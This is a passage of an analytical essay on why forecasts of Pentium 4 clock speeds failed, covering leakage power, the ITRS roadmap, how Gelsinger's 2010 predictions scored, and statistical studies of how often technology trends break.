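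Sebastian Nickel's *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* traces the physics back further, to the 1974 paper that introduced Dennard scaling. In it, Dennard and colleagues wrote that a transistor's behaviour below threshold "does not scale as desired". In 1995 Dennard and two coauthors published design guidelines for the years up to 2004, when Prescott went on sale, and expected both kinds of leakage to stay fairly unproblematic until then.

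### Warnings from inside Intel

The 1998 warning came from people who were developing the processes that NetBurst would use. Scott Thompson managed the design of Intel's 130 nm transistor, and Mark Bohr directed development of the 180 nm and 130 nm processes. *MOS Scaling*, which they wrote with Packan for Intel's own technical journal, concluded that the usual way of shrinking transistors would reach its limits with the 130 nm process, due in 2002. The insulator under the gate could be no thinner than about 1.6 nm, because at that thickness as much current would tunnel through it as leaked through the switched-off transistor. The threshold voltage could be no lower than about 0.25 volts. Leakage had been 0.01 percent of active power in the 1,000 nm generation and was projected to reach nearly 10 percent at 100 nm.

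They also looked for ways around the limit. Lowering the threshold voltage far enough to keep performance on trend for one more generation would multiply leakage by 100. Mixing fast, leaky transistors with slower ones on the same chip would gain one generation at most, and the three alternative transistor designs they examined offered little benefit. Their main hope was a new insulating material.

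Intel soon went past some of these limits. The article put the shortest workable gate at 100 nm, but by September 2001 Intel was selling chips with 70 nm gates. By the 90 nm generation, its insulator was 1.2 nm thick. The limits depended on how much leakage Thompson and colleagues considered acceptable, and Intel passed them by accepting more leakage. An outsider in 2001 could easily have taken the article for a false alarm.

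The 1998 estimate of leakage was, if anything, too low. Prescott lost a third to a half of its power to leakage. That is 50 to 100 percent of its active power, or five to ten times the estimate. But Borkar projected that leakage would grow about fivefold per generation, and at that rate the estimate was off by only one to one and a half generations, or two to three years.

In 1999 Borkar extended Intel's trends in clock speed, voltage, capacitance and chip area to 2010. Counting only active power, without leakage, he projected that a chip would use about 2,000 watts, up from 100 watts in 1999, or about 10,000 watts if the voltage stopped falling. Even with a falling voltage, the chip would draw about 3,000 amperes. Intel's processors had surpassed the power per unit of area of a kitchen hot plate's heating coil several years earlier. Borkar expected power to be among "the primary limiters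 of performance and integration".

Borkar did not conclude that clock speeds would stop rising. His main remedy was to limit the size of the chip. A chip 15 mm on a side would stay near 100 watts, and one 22 mm on a side near 200. This is hard to reconcile with his own trends. Chip area growing by 25 percent per generation roughly triples in five generations, so holding it constant would reduce a twentyfold rise in power by a factor of only about 3, and another trend would also have to change. Borkar showed that Intel's trends could not all continue together, but he left open which of them would end.

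Gelsinger took up the argument in February 2001, three months after the Pentium 4 went on sale, in a talk to the main annual conference on chip design. He cited and thanked Borkar. He said processors would soon need "prohibitively large" amounts of power if transistor numbers and clock speeds kept doubling every two years while the voltage barely fell, and that "business as usual" would not work.

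Gelsinger's proposals all raised performance without raising clock speed. They were based on his colleague Fred Pollack's rule of thumb that a new design on the same process takes twice the area and gives only 1.4 times the performance. One proposal was to put several processors on one chip, which Intel did four years later. Another was to let one processor work on two streams of instructions at once, which added about 10 percent to the logic and could add more than 30 percent to the work done. A third was to use larger on-chip memory, since memory uses about a tenth of the power of logic.

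He closed by referring to the 1989 forecast and "boldly" predicting that a processor in 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz.

That was below the existing trend, but by his own argument it was probably still far too high. Suppose the chip keeps its area and goes through five shrinks, each of which raises capacitance per unit of area by about 32 percent and, as had become normal, lowers the voltage by 15 percent. Capacitance then rises by a factor of 4, and the square of the voltage falls to a fifth. With the clock running 13 to 20 times as fast as the first Pentium 4's,

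4 × 0.2 × 13 to 20 ≈ 10 to 16

so active power rises ten- to sixteenfold. If the voltage fell by the full 30 percent each time, power would only about double. The prediction therefore made sense if the voltage returned to its old rate of decline, and leakage was what prevented that.

The most accurate of these warnings came that September, when Rusu (2001), in *Trends and Challenges in VLSI Technology Scaling Towards 100nm*, estimated leakage's share of total power at various temperatures for a processor 15 mm on a side. For the 130 nm generation, the share ran from 1 percent at 30 °C to 26 percent at 110 °C. For the next generation, which the industry then called 100 nm and Intel sold as 90 nm, it ran from 6 to 56 percent. Between 80 and 100 °C it was 33 to 49 percent, almost exactly the range of later estimates for Prescott.

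More than two years before Prescott went on sale, Intel engineer Rusu had correctly estimated the leakage share, but he assumed too low a supply voltage. He used 0.7 volts, and Prescott's setting was 1.25 to 1.40 volts. At Prescott's voltage, the same circuit at the same clock speed would use three to four times as much active power. Rusu's conclusion was also more optimistic than his numbers justified. He told his audience that Intel had "not found a fundamental barrier" to extending Moore's Law and that the challenges were power and efficiency.

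### The industry's roadmap

Intel was not alone in expecting very high clock speeds. Industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly drew up the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a set of tables of what chipmakers would need over the next fifteen years, and published a full edition every odd-numbered year. The 2001 edition had 839 contributors, according to a summary by Allan, Edenfeld and four colleagues. Three of the six worked for Intel, so the roadmap is not a fully independent check on the company's views.

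The clock speeds for the 2001 edition come from *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), a set of slides by Kahng, who chaired the working group on design. The later figures come from ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007).

| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition (GHz) | Fastest Pentium 4 (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | – | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.3 | – | 3.06 |
| 2003 | 3.1 | – | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | – | 3.8 |
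| 2005 | 5.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 | – |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.9 | – |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 7.3 | – |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 | – |

The 2001 edition was more cautious than the trend Intel was extending. Its projected clock speeds double about every three years until 2010 and about every five years after that. They pass 10 GHz in about 2009, near the late end of the range Intel gave in December 2000. Actual chips were faster than projected until 2003 and only 5 percent slower in 2004. The gap widened in 2005, when the roadmap projected 5.2 GHz and Intel had stopped at 3.8 GHz.

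Kahng also showed a much lower path, which the industry had drawn up in 2000 for the case in which designers added nothing to the gains from shorter gates. It gave 1.7 GHz for 2005 and 3.4 GHz for 2011. By the time of his talk in June 2002, Intel was already selling a 2.4 GHz chip, so the low path looked discredited. Clock speeds had also risen faster than Intel forecast in 1989 and 1996.

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the chapter on processors, explains where the numbers came from. Like Borkar, the working group credited the past doubling of clock speed per generation to both faster transistors and shorter pipeline stages. It measured stages in delays of a standard inverter, the simplest logic gate, and found that a clock cycle had shrunk from 32 delays at 180 nm to 26 at 130 nm. The group gave three reasons why this could not continue. Circuits cannot produce a clean clock pulse shorter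 than 6 to 8 delays, every stage loses 1 to 3 delays to overhead, and a processor needs 14 to 16 delays for basic steps such as adding two 64-bit numbers or reading its nearest memory. The group therefore assumed a cycle of 16 delays from the 90 nm generation on, so clocks would then speed up only as fast as transistors did.

That was a real forecast of a trend break, and it was right about the generation. But power is not among the three reasons. Nickel compared successive editions and found three reasons in 2001, four in 2003 and 2005, and an explicit limit on power only in 2007. He called this "very puzzling".

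He is right about the paragraph on clock speed, but the same chapter discusses power a few lines later. The working group wrote that affordable packaging "cannot continue to support" the past pattern of slowly falling voltages and doubling clock speeds. Processors that continued existing techniques would exceed the power limit more than twentyfold by 2016, the end of the roadmap. The chapter also describes chips with several processors from the 130 nm generation on because, as a footnote explains, two processors at half the clock speed and half the voltage can do the work of one for a quarter of the active power. By the end of 2001, the industry had published both the limit that stopped NetBurst and the remedy Intel adopted.

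The omission looks odder because, by Kahng's account of how the roadmap worked, his working group set the figures for both maximum clock speed and total chip power. The group treated the gap between them as a research task. In his slides, Kahng calls for a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016, and the table's 28.8 GHz for that year depended on that improvement.

The transistor tables had a similar problem. The group responsible for them set a goal of making transistors 17 percent faster each year, as in the past, and worked out what that would require. In the figures Kahng presented, the threshold voltage for fast processors falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007 and 0.003 in 2016. A threshold that low is practically no barrier to current, so leakage per micron of transistor width rises a thousandfold. The extrapolated speed was an input to these tables, so they were not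 evidence that the speed was achievable. The chapter on processors notes this circularity, in which transistor designers had read past clock-speed trends as requirements and those requirements led to leaky transistors.

In 2007, nearly three years after Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium, the industry cut its forecast for clock speed growth to about 8 percent a year to keep a chip within 200 watts, though it still expected transistors to get 17 percent faster each year. The 2001 edition of its roadmap had projected 0.7 volts for 2007 and 0.4 for 2016, and the 2007 edition raised these to 1.1 and 0.8. The doubled voltage for 2016 alone removes much of the room for higher clock speeds. Nickel reports that the 2011 edition cut clock speed growth again, to about 4 percent a year. By then, *A power-constrained MPU roadmap for the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* (Jeong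 and Kahng, 2009) had described a model of future processors that included the power limit.

### Why the projections stayed high

Nickel emailed a number of people in the industry to ask whether the 2007 revisions showed that earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown, or only that the industry had set ambitious targets until it had to admit defeat. Most of those who answered explained the technology. Only Robert Dennard addressed the question. He declined to comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts" and said that predicting the future is difficult. He added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game," and said he thought Texas Instruments had quit too early.

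Dennard's reply suggests that people knew about the limit and expected to get around it. Nickel similarly thought that the industry had understood the problems long before they became critical, but was much less sure whether anyone would solve them. Chipmakers had good precedent for optimism, since they had run into power limits twice before and escaped by changing the type of transistor circuit. "We've been bailed out by technology in the past", Naffziger (2006) wrote on a slide. According to the University of Washington lecture slides *Dark silicon, Shiny objects, and the uncertain future*, people in 1998 also expected the wavelength of the light used to print chips to end Moore's Law within three to five years, but it did not.

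The roadmap's warnings tended to be postponed. Its editors printed a number in red when nobody knew how to manufacture what it called for. In Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments said that a few red items from 1999 had been solved but most remained, and that some of those had been moved out by a year or more because members felt the industry had a little more time.

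But the earlier escapes relied on a replacement that already existed. CMOS, the circuit type that rescued the industry in the 1980s, was by then about twenty years old. Nickel found that both the 1995 and 2003 editions of a standard textbook by Jan Rabaey said there did not seem to be "a new technology around the corner" this time. Thompson and colleagues had looked for one in 1998 without success. The new insulator they hoped for arrived in 2007, but it dealt only with tunnelling, not the threshold problem. On this explanation, a history of overcoming limits is a fair reason to extrapolate past the next one, but a much better reason when someone can name the replacement. Anyone who projected 20 GHz in 2001 was relying on an invention that Intel's own transistor engineers had failed to find.

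Another possibility is that the numbers were targets for what would have to happen to meet some goal, rather than forecasts of what their makers thought would happen. In 2007 ITRS described the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should go, and called it a serious mistake to treat red numbers as sure to come true. High targets can be sensible even when they are unlikely to be met, because a toolmaker who prepares for a chip that never arrives wastes some money, but one who is unprepared when it arrives may lose the market. Nickel makes the general point that the best bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

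The disclaimer may partly reflect hindsight, since the foreword to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) says the document "predicts the main trends" for the next fifteen years. But the distinction existed by 2002, when Kahng listed "requirement" against "prediction" as one of the roadmap's tensions. The 2007 edition also concedes that the targets were partly self-fulfilling, because companies measured themselves against them, and that targets with a known solution could reasonably guide forecasts.

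This explains the far columns of the roadmap fairly well, but it explains Intel's figures much less well. Gelsinger used the word "predicted", and Otellini gave 5 GHz for a specific chip due the following year. To the extent that the figures were targets, missing them is weak evidence against extrapolation, because nobody was claiming that the trend would hold. The lesson is to find out what a published number was for before scoring it or using it as a forecast.

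Marketing is a third possible explanation. Commercial interest probably made the claims more emphatic and more frequent, but there is little evidence that it created them. Intel sold processors by the gigahertz, and its executives had an obvious interest in saying that the design they had just launched had years of growth left. According to a footnote in the 2001 roadmap, marketing would have to shift its emphasis from frequency to "throughput" or "utility", which implies that the emphasis had been on frequency. If marketing were the main cause, outsiders should have discounted what Intel said on stage. But Gelsinger gave his projection of 20 to 30 GHz to an audience of chip designers, minutes after telling them why power made the old approach impossible, and engineers from Intel's competitors helped produce the roadmap's projection of 11.5 GHz for 2010.

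Finally, people may have known about leakage but misjudged when it would matter and how much. Otellini's 5 GHz forecast is the best evidence for this, because a company gains little from announcing a speed that its customers will see it miss within two years. The industry's timetable was also late. Kahng's slides from June 2002 described leakage in fast processors as a problem "especially for 2007 and beyond", but Prescott ran into it in 2004. Rusu's estimate shows that at least some people at Intel had the leakage share about right, so the larger mistake was probably about voltage. Intel's December 2000 announcement, Rusu's slides and the roadmap all assumed that the supply voltage would soon fall well below the level where it stayed.

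An error of two or three years is serious for a company planning a product, but it matters less for a ten-year forecast. A forecaster could have used the limit without knowing its date, and every number in the two estimates that follow was in print by the end of 2001. Borkar's 2,000 watts for 2010 was 10 to 20 times the 100 to 200 watts he considered realistic. If lowering the clock speed were the only way to remove that excess, the roughly 40 GHz that the two-year doubling trend gives for 2010 would fall to 2 to 4 GHz. The same calculation with the roadmap's figures for 2016, 28.8 GHz and a twentyfold excess, gives 1.4 GHz, slower than the first Pentium 4. Both estimates are crude, since designers had other ways to save power, and the second is clearly too low. But both are much closer to the 3.8 GHz that NetBurst reached than the extrapolated clock speeds are.

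## What kept improving after clock speeds stopped?

After clock speeds stalled, the number of transistors on a processor kept doubling about every two years, and the total arithmetic a chip could do per second also kept rising. But the speed of a single sequence of instructions, which most programs depended on, improved more slowly. Gelsinger's forecast of February 2001 is a convenient test because it covered several quantities. Gelsinger predicted that a microprocessor in 2010 would have a clock speed of 20 to 30 GHz, contain a billion transistors and perform more than a trillion operations per second.

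### Scoring the forecast for 2010

The table compares these numbers with those of two Intel processors, an IBM mainframe processor and a graphics processor, all from 2010. A graphics processor is a chip designed to draw images by doing many slow operations at once. A core is one of several processors on a single chip.

| | Forecast | Intel Core i7-980X (desktop) | Intel Xeon X7560 (server) | IBM z196 (mainframe) | NVIDIA Tesla C2050 (graphics) |
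|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 1 | 1.17 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 20 to 30 | 3.33 | 2.26 | 5.2 | 1.15 |
| Peak arithmetic operations per second (billions) | over 1,000 | 160 | 145 | – | 1,030 |
| Cores | – | 6 | 8 | 4 | 448 |
| Power (W) | – | 130 | 130 | – | 238 |

The transistor forecast was right. AnandTech's *The Core i7 980X Review* gives a count of 1.17 billion transistors for Intel's top desktop chip, and Intel put its largest server chip at 2.3 billion. The count doubled every 1.94 years between the first Pentium 4, which had 42 million transistors, and the i7-980X. Gelsinger had measured a doubling time of 1.96 years for the three decades before 2001, so the trend continued at almost the same rate while clock speeds stopped rising.

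The clock speed forecast was six to nine times too high for the desktop chip. Even IBM's z196, which *System z* (Slegel, 2010) called the fastest processor in the world, ran at only about a quarter of the lowest speed in Gelsinger's range. IBM sold it in modules that gave off up to 1,800 watts and needed refrigeration or water cooling. IBM's mainframe clocks had more than quadrupled since 2003, while desktop clocks stood still, but they started from only 1.2 GHz, and IBM's next chip, in 2012, ran at 5.5 GHz. Customers who paid for the cooling got somewhat higher clock speeds, which levelled off a few years after desktop speeds did.

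The third number is harder to score, because Gelsinger did not define an operation. The figures in the table count additions and multiplications. A blogger writing as mrb gives the sum for an earlier Intel chip: two operations, on four numbers at once, times the number of cores, times the clock speed. For the i7-980X that is

2 × 4 × 6 × 3.33 GHz = 160 billion per second

or about a sixth of the forecast. If Gelsinger meant instructions, as in Intel's 1989 forecast, the miss is larger. Six cores that each complete at most four instructions per cycle manage 80 billion per second, a twelfth of a trillion.

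A trillion operations per second at 20 to 30 GHz requires 33 to 50 operations per cycle, whereas the 1989 forecast implied three. Gelsinger was therefore already counting on a lot of parallel work, and the same paper recommended both multiple processors per chip and instructions that act on several numbers at once. The i7-980X could do 48 operations per cycle, within the 33 to 50 range. On this reading, Intel delivered the parallelism and missed a trillion operations per second almost entirely because clock speeds fell short.

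NVIDIA's chip did reach a trillion operations per second, with a slower clock than the first Pentium 4's. *Tesla C2050 / C2070 GPU Computing Processor* (2010) lists 1.03 trillion in single precision, the less exact of two standard number formats, and half that in the more exact one. But Gelsinger was writing about microprocessors, and a graphics processor can't replace one in most computers, so the forecast of a trillion operations was half right at best.

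### Where the extra transistors went

Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* puts the recent gain in the number of times transistors can switch per unit of energy at a factor of 2 per process generation, down from 2.8 under Dennard scaling. A 30 percent shrink gives about that gain when the voltage falls by only 15 percent. Doubling the number of transistors uses the entire gain, so the clock speed can't rise unless the chip uses more power.

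Intel's desktop chips followed this pattern closely. Intel (2010) listed the six-core i7-980X beside the i7-975, a quad-core chip from the previous process generation. Both ran at 3.33 GHz and needed cooling for 130 watts, so the newer chip had two more cores but no increase in clock speed. Designers could also trade clock speed for cores within a generation. At 130 watts, Intel offered a server chip with eight cores at 2.26 GHz or six at 2.66 GHz. The eight-core version ran at a 15 percent lower clock speed, but its cores together completed 13 percent more cycles per second.

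Extra cores were also a better use of transistors than one bigger core. Under Pollack's rule, doubling a core's area gives 40 percent more performance. AnandTech quoted Borkar's estimate that two smaller processors can do 70 to 80 percent more work, but objected that almost every program would get the 40 percent without changes, while only a few would easily get the 70 to 80 percent and the rest would need expensive rewriting.

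Intel also got more work out of each cycle. The Core design that replaced NetBurst had a 14-stage pipeline, less than half of Prescott's, and could complete four instructions per cycle instead of three. Intel promised that Core chips running below 3 GHz would deliver 40 percent more performance than its dual-core NetBurst chips while using 40 percent less power. Much of that was probably a one-time gain from abandoning the long pipeline.

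None of this would have helped if leakage had kept growing. AnandTech estimated in 2005 that a 45 nm Pentium 4 would lose 100 to 150 watts to leakage unless engineers found countermeasures. One was the new gate insulator that Thompson and colleagues had hoped for, known as a high-k material. The gate's capacitance per unit of area follows

capacitance ∝ *k* / thickness

where *k* measures how strongly the insulator responds to an electric field. A material with five times the *k* can be five times as thick and give the gate the same control over the channel. Intel expected the change to cut tunnelling more than a hundredfold.

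Intel introduced high-k insulators with its 45 nm process, but clock speeds did not start rising quickly again. The i7-975, made with that process, had a lower clock speed than the last Pentium 4. The insulators removed an obstacle to further shrinking but did not reduce subthreshold leakage, which still kept the voltage from falling much.

### Slow clocks and many operations

Graphics processors went furthest in trading clock speed for parallel work. A graphics chip can calculate the colour of each point in an image separately, so it gains little from finishing any one point quickly. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) describes NVIDIA's GTX280, which had 30 simple processors at 1.3 GHz, each with eight arithmetic units that carried out the same instruction on different data. When one group of calculations had to wait for memory, the processor switched to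 another. An ordinary core uses much of its area for predicting branches and reordering instructions to finish one task sooner, so fewer cores fit on a chip.

Lee and colleagues, who worked for Intel, compared NVIDIA's GTX280 graphics chip with a quad-core Intel chip at 3.2 GHz on 14 highly parallel tasks. Earlier studies had reported that graphics processors were 10 to 1,000 times faster. After tuning the programs for both chips, Lee and colleagues found that the graphics chip was 2.5 times faster on average. It was 3.9 times faster at multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), but it was slower at sorting and took twice as long on a physics task whose parts had to keep waiting for one another. mrb complained that Intel had picked an outdated NVIDIA chip and ignored price. But the comparison also favoured NVIDIA by leaving out the time needed to move data to the graphics chip.

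The advantage grew with the number of transistors. NVIDIA's *SC09 Fermi Overview* (2009) lists three successive designs, with 128 cores on 681 million transistors, 240 on 1.4 billion, and 512 on 3.0 billion. NVIDIA uses "core" for a single arithmetic unit, so these counts are not comparable with Intel's. The number of cores roughly doubled each time the number of transistors did, without needing a higher clock speed.

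Neural networks happened to suit such chips well, because training one consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and a chip can calculate each entry of the product independently. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns also takes about *n*³ multiplications on only 2*n*² numbers, so with large matrices the arithmetic units spend little time waiting for data. Updates to the network must still happen in order, but each one contains enough arithmetic to keep thousands of units busy. Training compute could therefore grow for years without faster clocks.

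### What other programs lost

Most programs in 2005 were not like that. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from *n* cores when a share *p* of a program's work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Together, the six cores of the i7-980X completed as many cycles per second as one core at 20 GHz, the bottom of Gelsinger's range. How much a user benefited depended on *p*. The third column below gives the clock speed a single core of the same design would have needed to match the six cores, ignoring memory delays.

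| Parallel share of the work | Speed-up from six cores | Equivalent single core (GHz) | Speed-up from unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 5.7 | 19.0 | 100 |

By 2010, Intel had in effect delivered its 10 GHz processor for programs that were at least 80 percent parallel. Guru3D's *Intel Core i7 980X review* found that going from four cores to six sped up programs that could use them almost proportionally. A program that used only one core ran at 3.33 GHz, or 3.6 GHz when the other cores were mostly idle.

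Many programs stayed in the top rows of the table. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* gives the example of Chrome, whose engine for running web page code uses a single sequence of instructions. Sperling wrote in *Are Processors Running Out Of Steam?* in 2014 that most software still could not take advantage of more cores. That year, Intel's desktop chips ran at 3.5 GHz, or 3.9 GHz in bursts, compared with 3.6 GHz for a new Pentium ten years earlier.

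Single-thread performance, the speed of a program on one core, kept improving, but estimates of the pace differ. AnandTech cites Swedish researchers who found growth of 58 percent a year from 1985 to 1996 and 41 percent from 1996 to 2004. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) reports that Bill Dally of NVIDIA had predicted 19 percent a year and later said the actual figure was closer to 5 percent. Preshing thought 5 percent was a little low, and NVIDIA had an interest in low figures for ordinary processors. Cadence cites work by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson that puts growth at 2 to 3 percent a year more recently.

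Over ten years, growth of 41 percent a year makes a program 31 times faster, while 5 percent makes it 1.6 times faster. Some of the later gain came from software. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, attributes it mainly to compilers, the programs that translate code for the processor, which had become able to find parallel work automatically. Rupp's transistor counts were still growing exponentially, reaching 19 billion for AMD's largest processor.

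### Which quantity to forecast

A forecaster in 2001 who extended transistor counts to 2010 would have been right, and one who extended clock speed would have been wrong by a factor of six or more. Both were using well-established trends from the same industry. The total arithmetic a chip can do lies between them, because it is a product:

operations per second = cores × operations per core per cycle × clock speed

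After clock speed stopped rising, the other two factors could still grow. A forecast of the product of all three is therefore safer than a forecast of any one factor, provided the factors can substitute for one another. They could for matrix multiplication, but extra cores did not help a program with a single sequence of instructions, and there the forecast of the product failed almost as badly as the forecast of clock speed.

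Ray Kurzweil projected both clock speed and computation per dollar in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the notes to his chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the values for 2001 to 2016 came from the industry roadmap, whose clock speeds never materialised. The error had little effect on the book's main argument, which relied on computation per dollar.

After a forecast fails, a defender can nearly always find a related quantity that kept growing, as a defender of Gelsinger could by pointing to NVIDIA's trillion operations. A forecaster therefore has to choose the quantity in advance, and the right choice depends on what the user wants. In 2001 a buyer of a faster Pentium 4 wanted existing programs to run faster, and clock speed was a fair measure of that only while designers kept the work per cycle roughly constant. A laboratory that trained neural networks wanted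 faster arithmetic and could write new programs to get it.

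## How often do technology trends break, and how can a forecast allow for it?

People still discuss NetBurst because its 10 GHz projection failed. Far fewer remember that Gelsinger's forecast of a billion transistors came true over the same decade. A researcher can't estimate how often trends break from famous failures alone, because they leave out the forecasts that succeeded. Estimating the rate requires choosing technologies without regard to how their trends ended, extrapolating each trend from a past date, and measuring every error.

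### Extrapolating 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested cost forecasts for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. For each technology, they had between 10 and 39 years of annual data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They used hindcasting, which means choosing a past year, fitting a formula to the earlier data, forecasting the cost in each later year and comparing it with the actual cost. Repeating this for every possible pair of years gave 37,745 forecast errors.

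They tested six formulas, of which two matter most here. One is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*)

This is straight-line extrapolation. The other is Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in 1936. Cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

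cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time, *x* is cumulative production, and *B*, *m* and *w* are constants fitted to each technology. A third formula, which combined the two, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. The remaining five did about equally well, with Wright's law slightly ahead.

The errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues expressed the error as a power of ten and found that the square root of the exponent started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.026 a year. This means a typical forecast was off by about 10 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 3 after twenty.

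The clock speed forecast did much worse. Doubling the first Pentium 4's speed every two years gives 48 GHz in November 2010, about 13 times NetBurst's final speed. But most of the 62 technologies improved slowly, and a slow trend leaves less room for large errors. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a forecaster needs an error estimate that fits the technology being forecast.

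### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived such an estimate. In their model the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling) and *n*(*t*) is the shock, whose standard deviation, or typical size, is *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year starts from wherever the previous one ended, so a bad year affects later years, which it would not do in an ordinary fitted line. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and extends it at the average rate of the last *m* yearly changes.

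Such a forecast goes wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and over *τ* years they add *τK*² to the variance, the expected squared error. The forecaster also has the growth rate slightly wrong, because *m* noisy changes give an average with a variance of *K*²/*m*. That mistake repeats every year, so over *τ* years it contributes *τ*² times as much. Together:

expected squared error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

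The table applies the formula to solar panels, for which Farmer and Lafond put *K* at 0.15. It gives the factor by which a forecast is typically too high or too low.

| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 20 yearly changes | Growth rate known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

When a forecast extends further ahead than the record is long, most of the error comes from misestimating the growth rate. A short record also makes *K* hard to estimate. The expected squared error is larger relative to the estimated *K*² than to the true *K*², by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for a record of five changes and 1.1 for twenty.

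Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, apparently because good and bad years come in runs. They allowed for this by letting 63 percent of each year's new shock carry over into the next. They chose that figure to match the errors, so the match with the errors' average size is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence that a single figure, applied to all 53 technologies, worked at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty.

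The result most relevant to NetBurst is that Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record to 16 yearly changes, roughly as they should if growth rates are constant. If growth rates changed often, older data would mislead the forecaster and shorter records would do better. Farmer and Lafond did see several clear trend breaks in their data, but judged them "not so large and so common" as to defeat forecasting. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, possibly because of such breaks, though few of the records are long enough to test this.

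### How far the sample can be trusted

These studies are not fully independent, because J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist, worked on both, and the second reuses much of the first one's database. Both included whatever technologies had published figures. Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they stop just before the 1973 oil shock, which would have been a severe test for products made from oil.

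Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster working in the past would not have known which trends to leave out. The sample therefore favours trends that lasted, and the true error rate is probably higher than the measured one. But some products, such as television sets, changed in quality over the years, which raises the measured rate by adding errors that cleaner data would remove.

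These studies measured costs, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with NetBurst. A manufacturer can cut the cost of a transistor with smaller features, larger factories, cheaper materials or fewer defects, and if one of these stops working, the others may continue. Clock speed depended on faster transistors and shorter pipeline stages, and both ran into the same power limit. A trend in a single engineering measure is probably more fragile than a trend in cost, but neither study tested that.

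The random-walk formula would still have worked surprisingly well for a forecaster in November 2000. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Doubling every two years is a rate of 0.35 in natural logarithms, which makes *K* about 0.28. With ten years of data, a ten-year horizon and the allowance for runs, the typical error is a factor of 5.4. One typical error either side of the central forecast of 48 GHz gives a range of 9 to 260 GHz. The chance of a result as low as 3.8 GHz was about 7 percent.

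The calculation is rough, because its *K* comes from the costs of other products. It also treats the two ends of its 95 percent range, 1.6 and 1,400 GHz, as equally likely. Chip designers in 2000 would have disagreed, because what they knew about power pointed to the lower end.

The formula would also have been slow to reveal the break. When the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 went on sale in November 2004, it was 37 percent below the line. With a *K* of 0.28, chance alone could plausibly produce a shortfall of up to about 43 percent over four years. By that November, Intel had cancelled Tejas and the 4 GHz Pentium 4. The chips' heat was much better evidence of a break than their clock speeds.

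### When predicting a break was the mistake

Predictions of limits also have a poor record, and a forecaster who takes NetBurst as a warning may make too many of them. The chip industry predicted several limits that it then passed. Intel soon made gates shorter than the length that Thompson and colleagues had called the shortest workable one. The 1999 edition of the industry's roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" by 2005, named after the red numbers in the roadmap. The 2001 edition moved the date up to as early as 2003.

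The wall was a false alarm about transistor counts, but clock speeds stalled almost exactly when the roadmap predicted trouble, and for reasons that were among its red items. Dennard was right that people often lost by betting against Moore's law, but a bet in 2001 against further growth in clock speed would have won. Any count of false alarms therefore has to record which quantity each one was about.

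Solar power is a clearer case of a trend that continued despite doubts. The data that Nagy and colleagues used ended in 2009, after several years in which expensive materials had raised the cost of solar panels. A forecaster who took that rise for a permanent break in the trend would have been wrong. Farmer and Lafond report that a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, down from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars), and that the cost had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. They expected the fall to continue but gave a chance of about 5 percent that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

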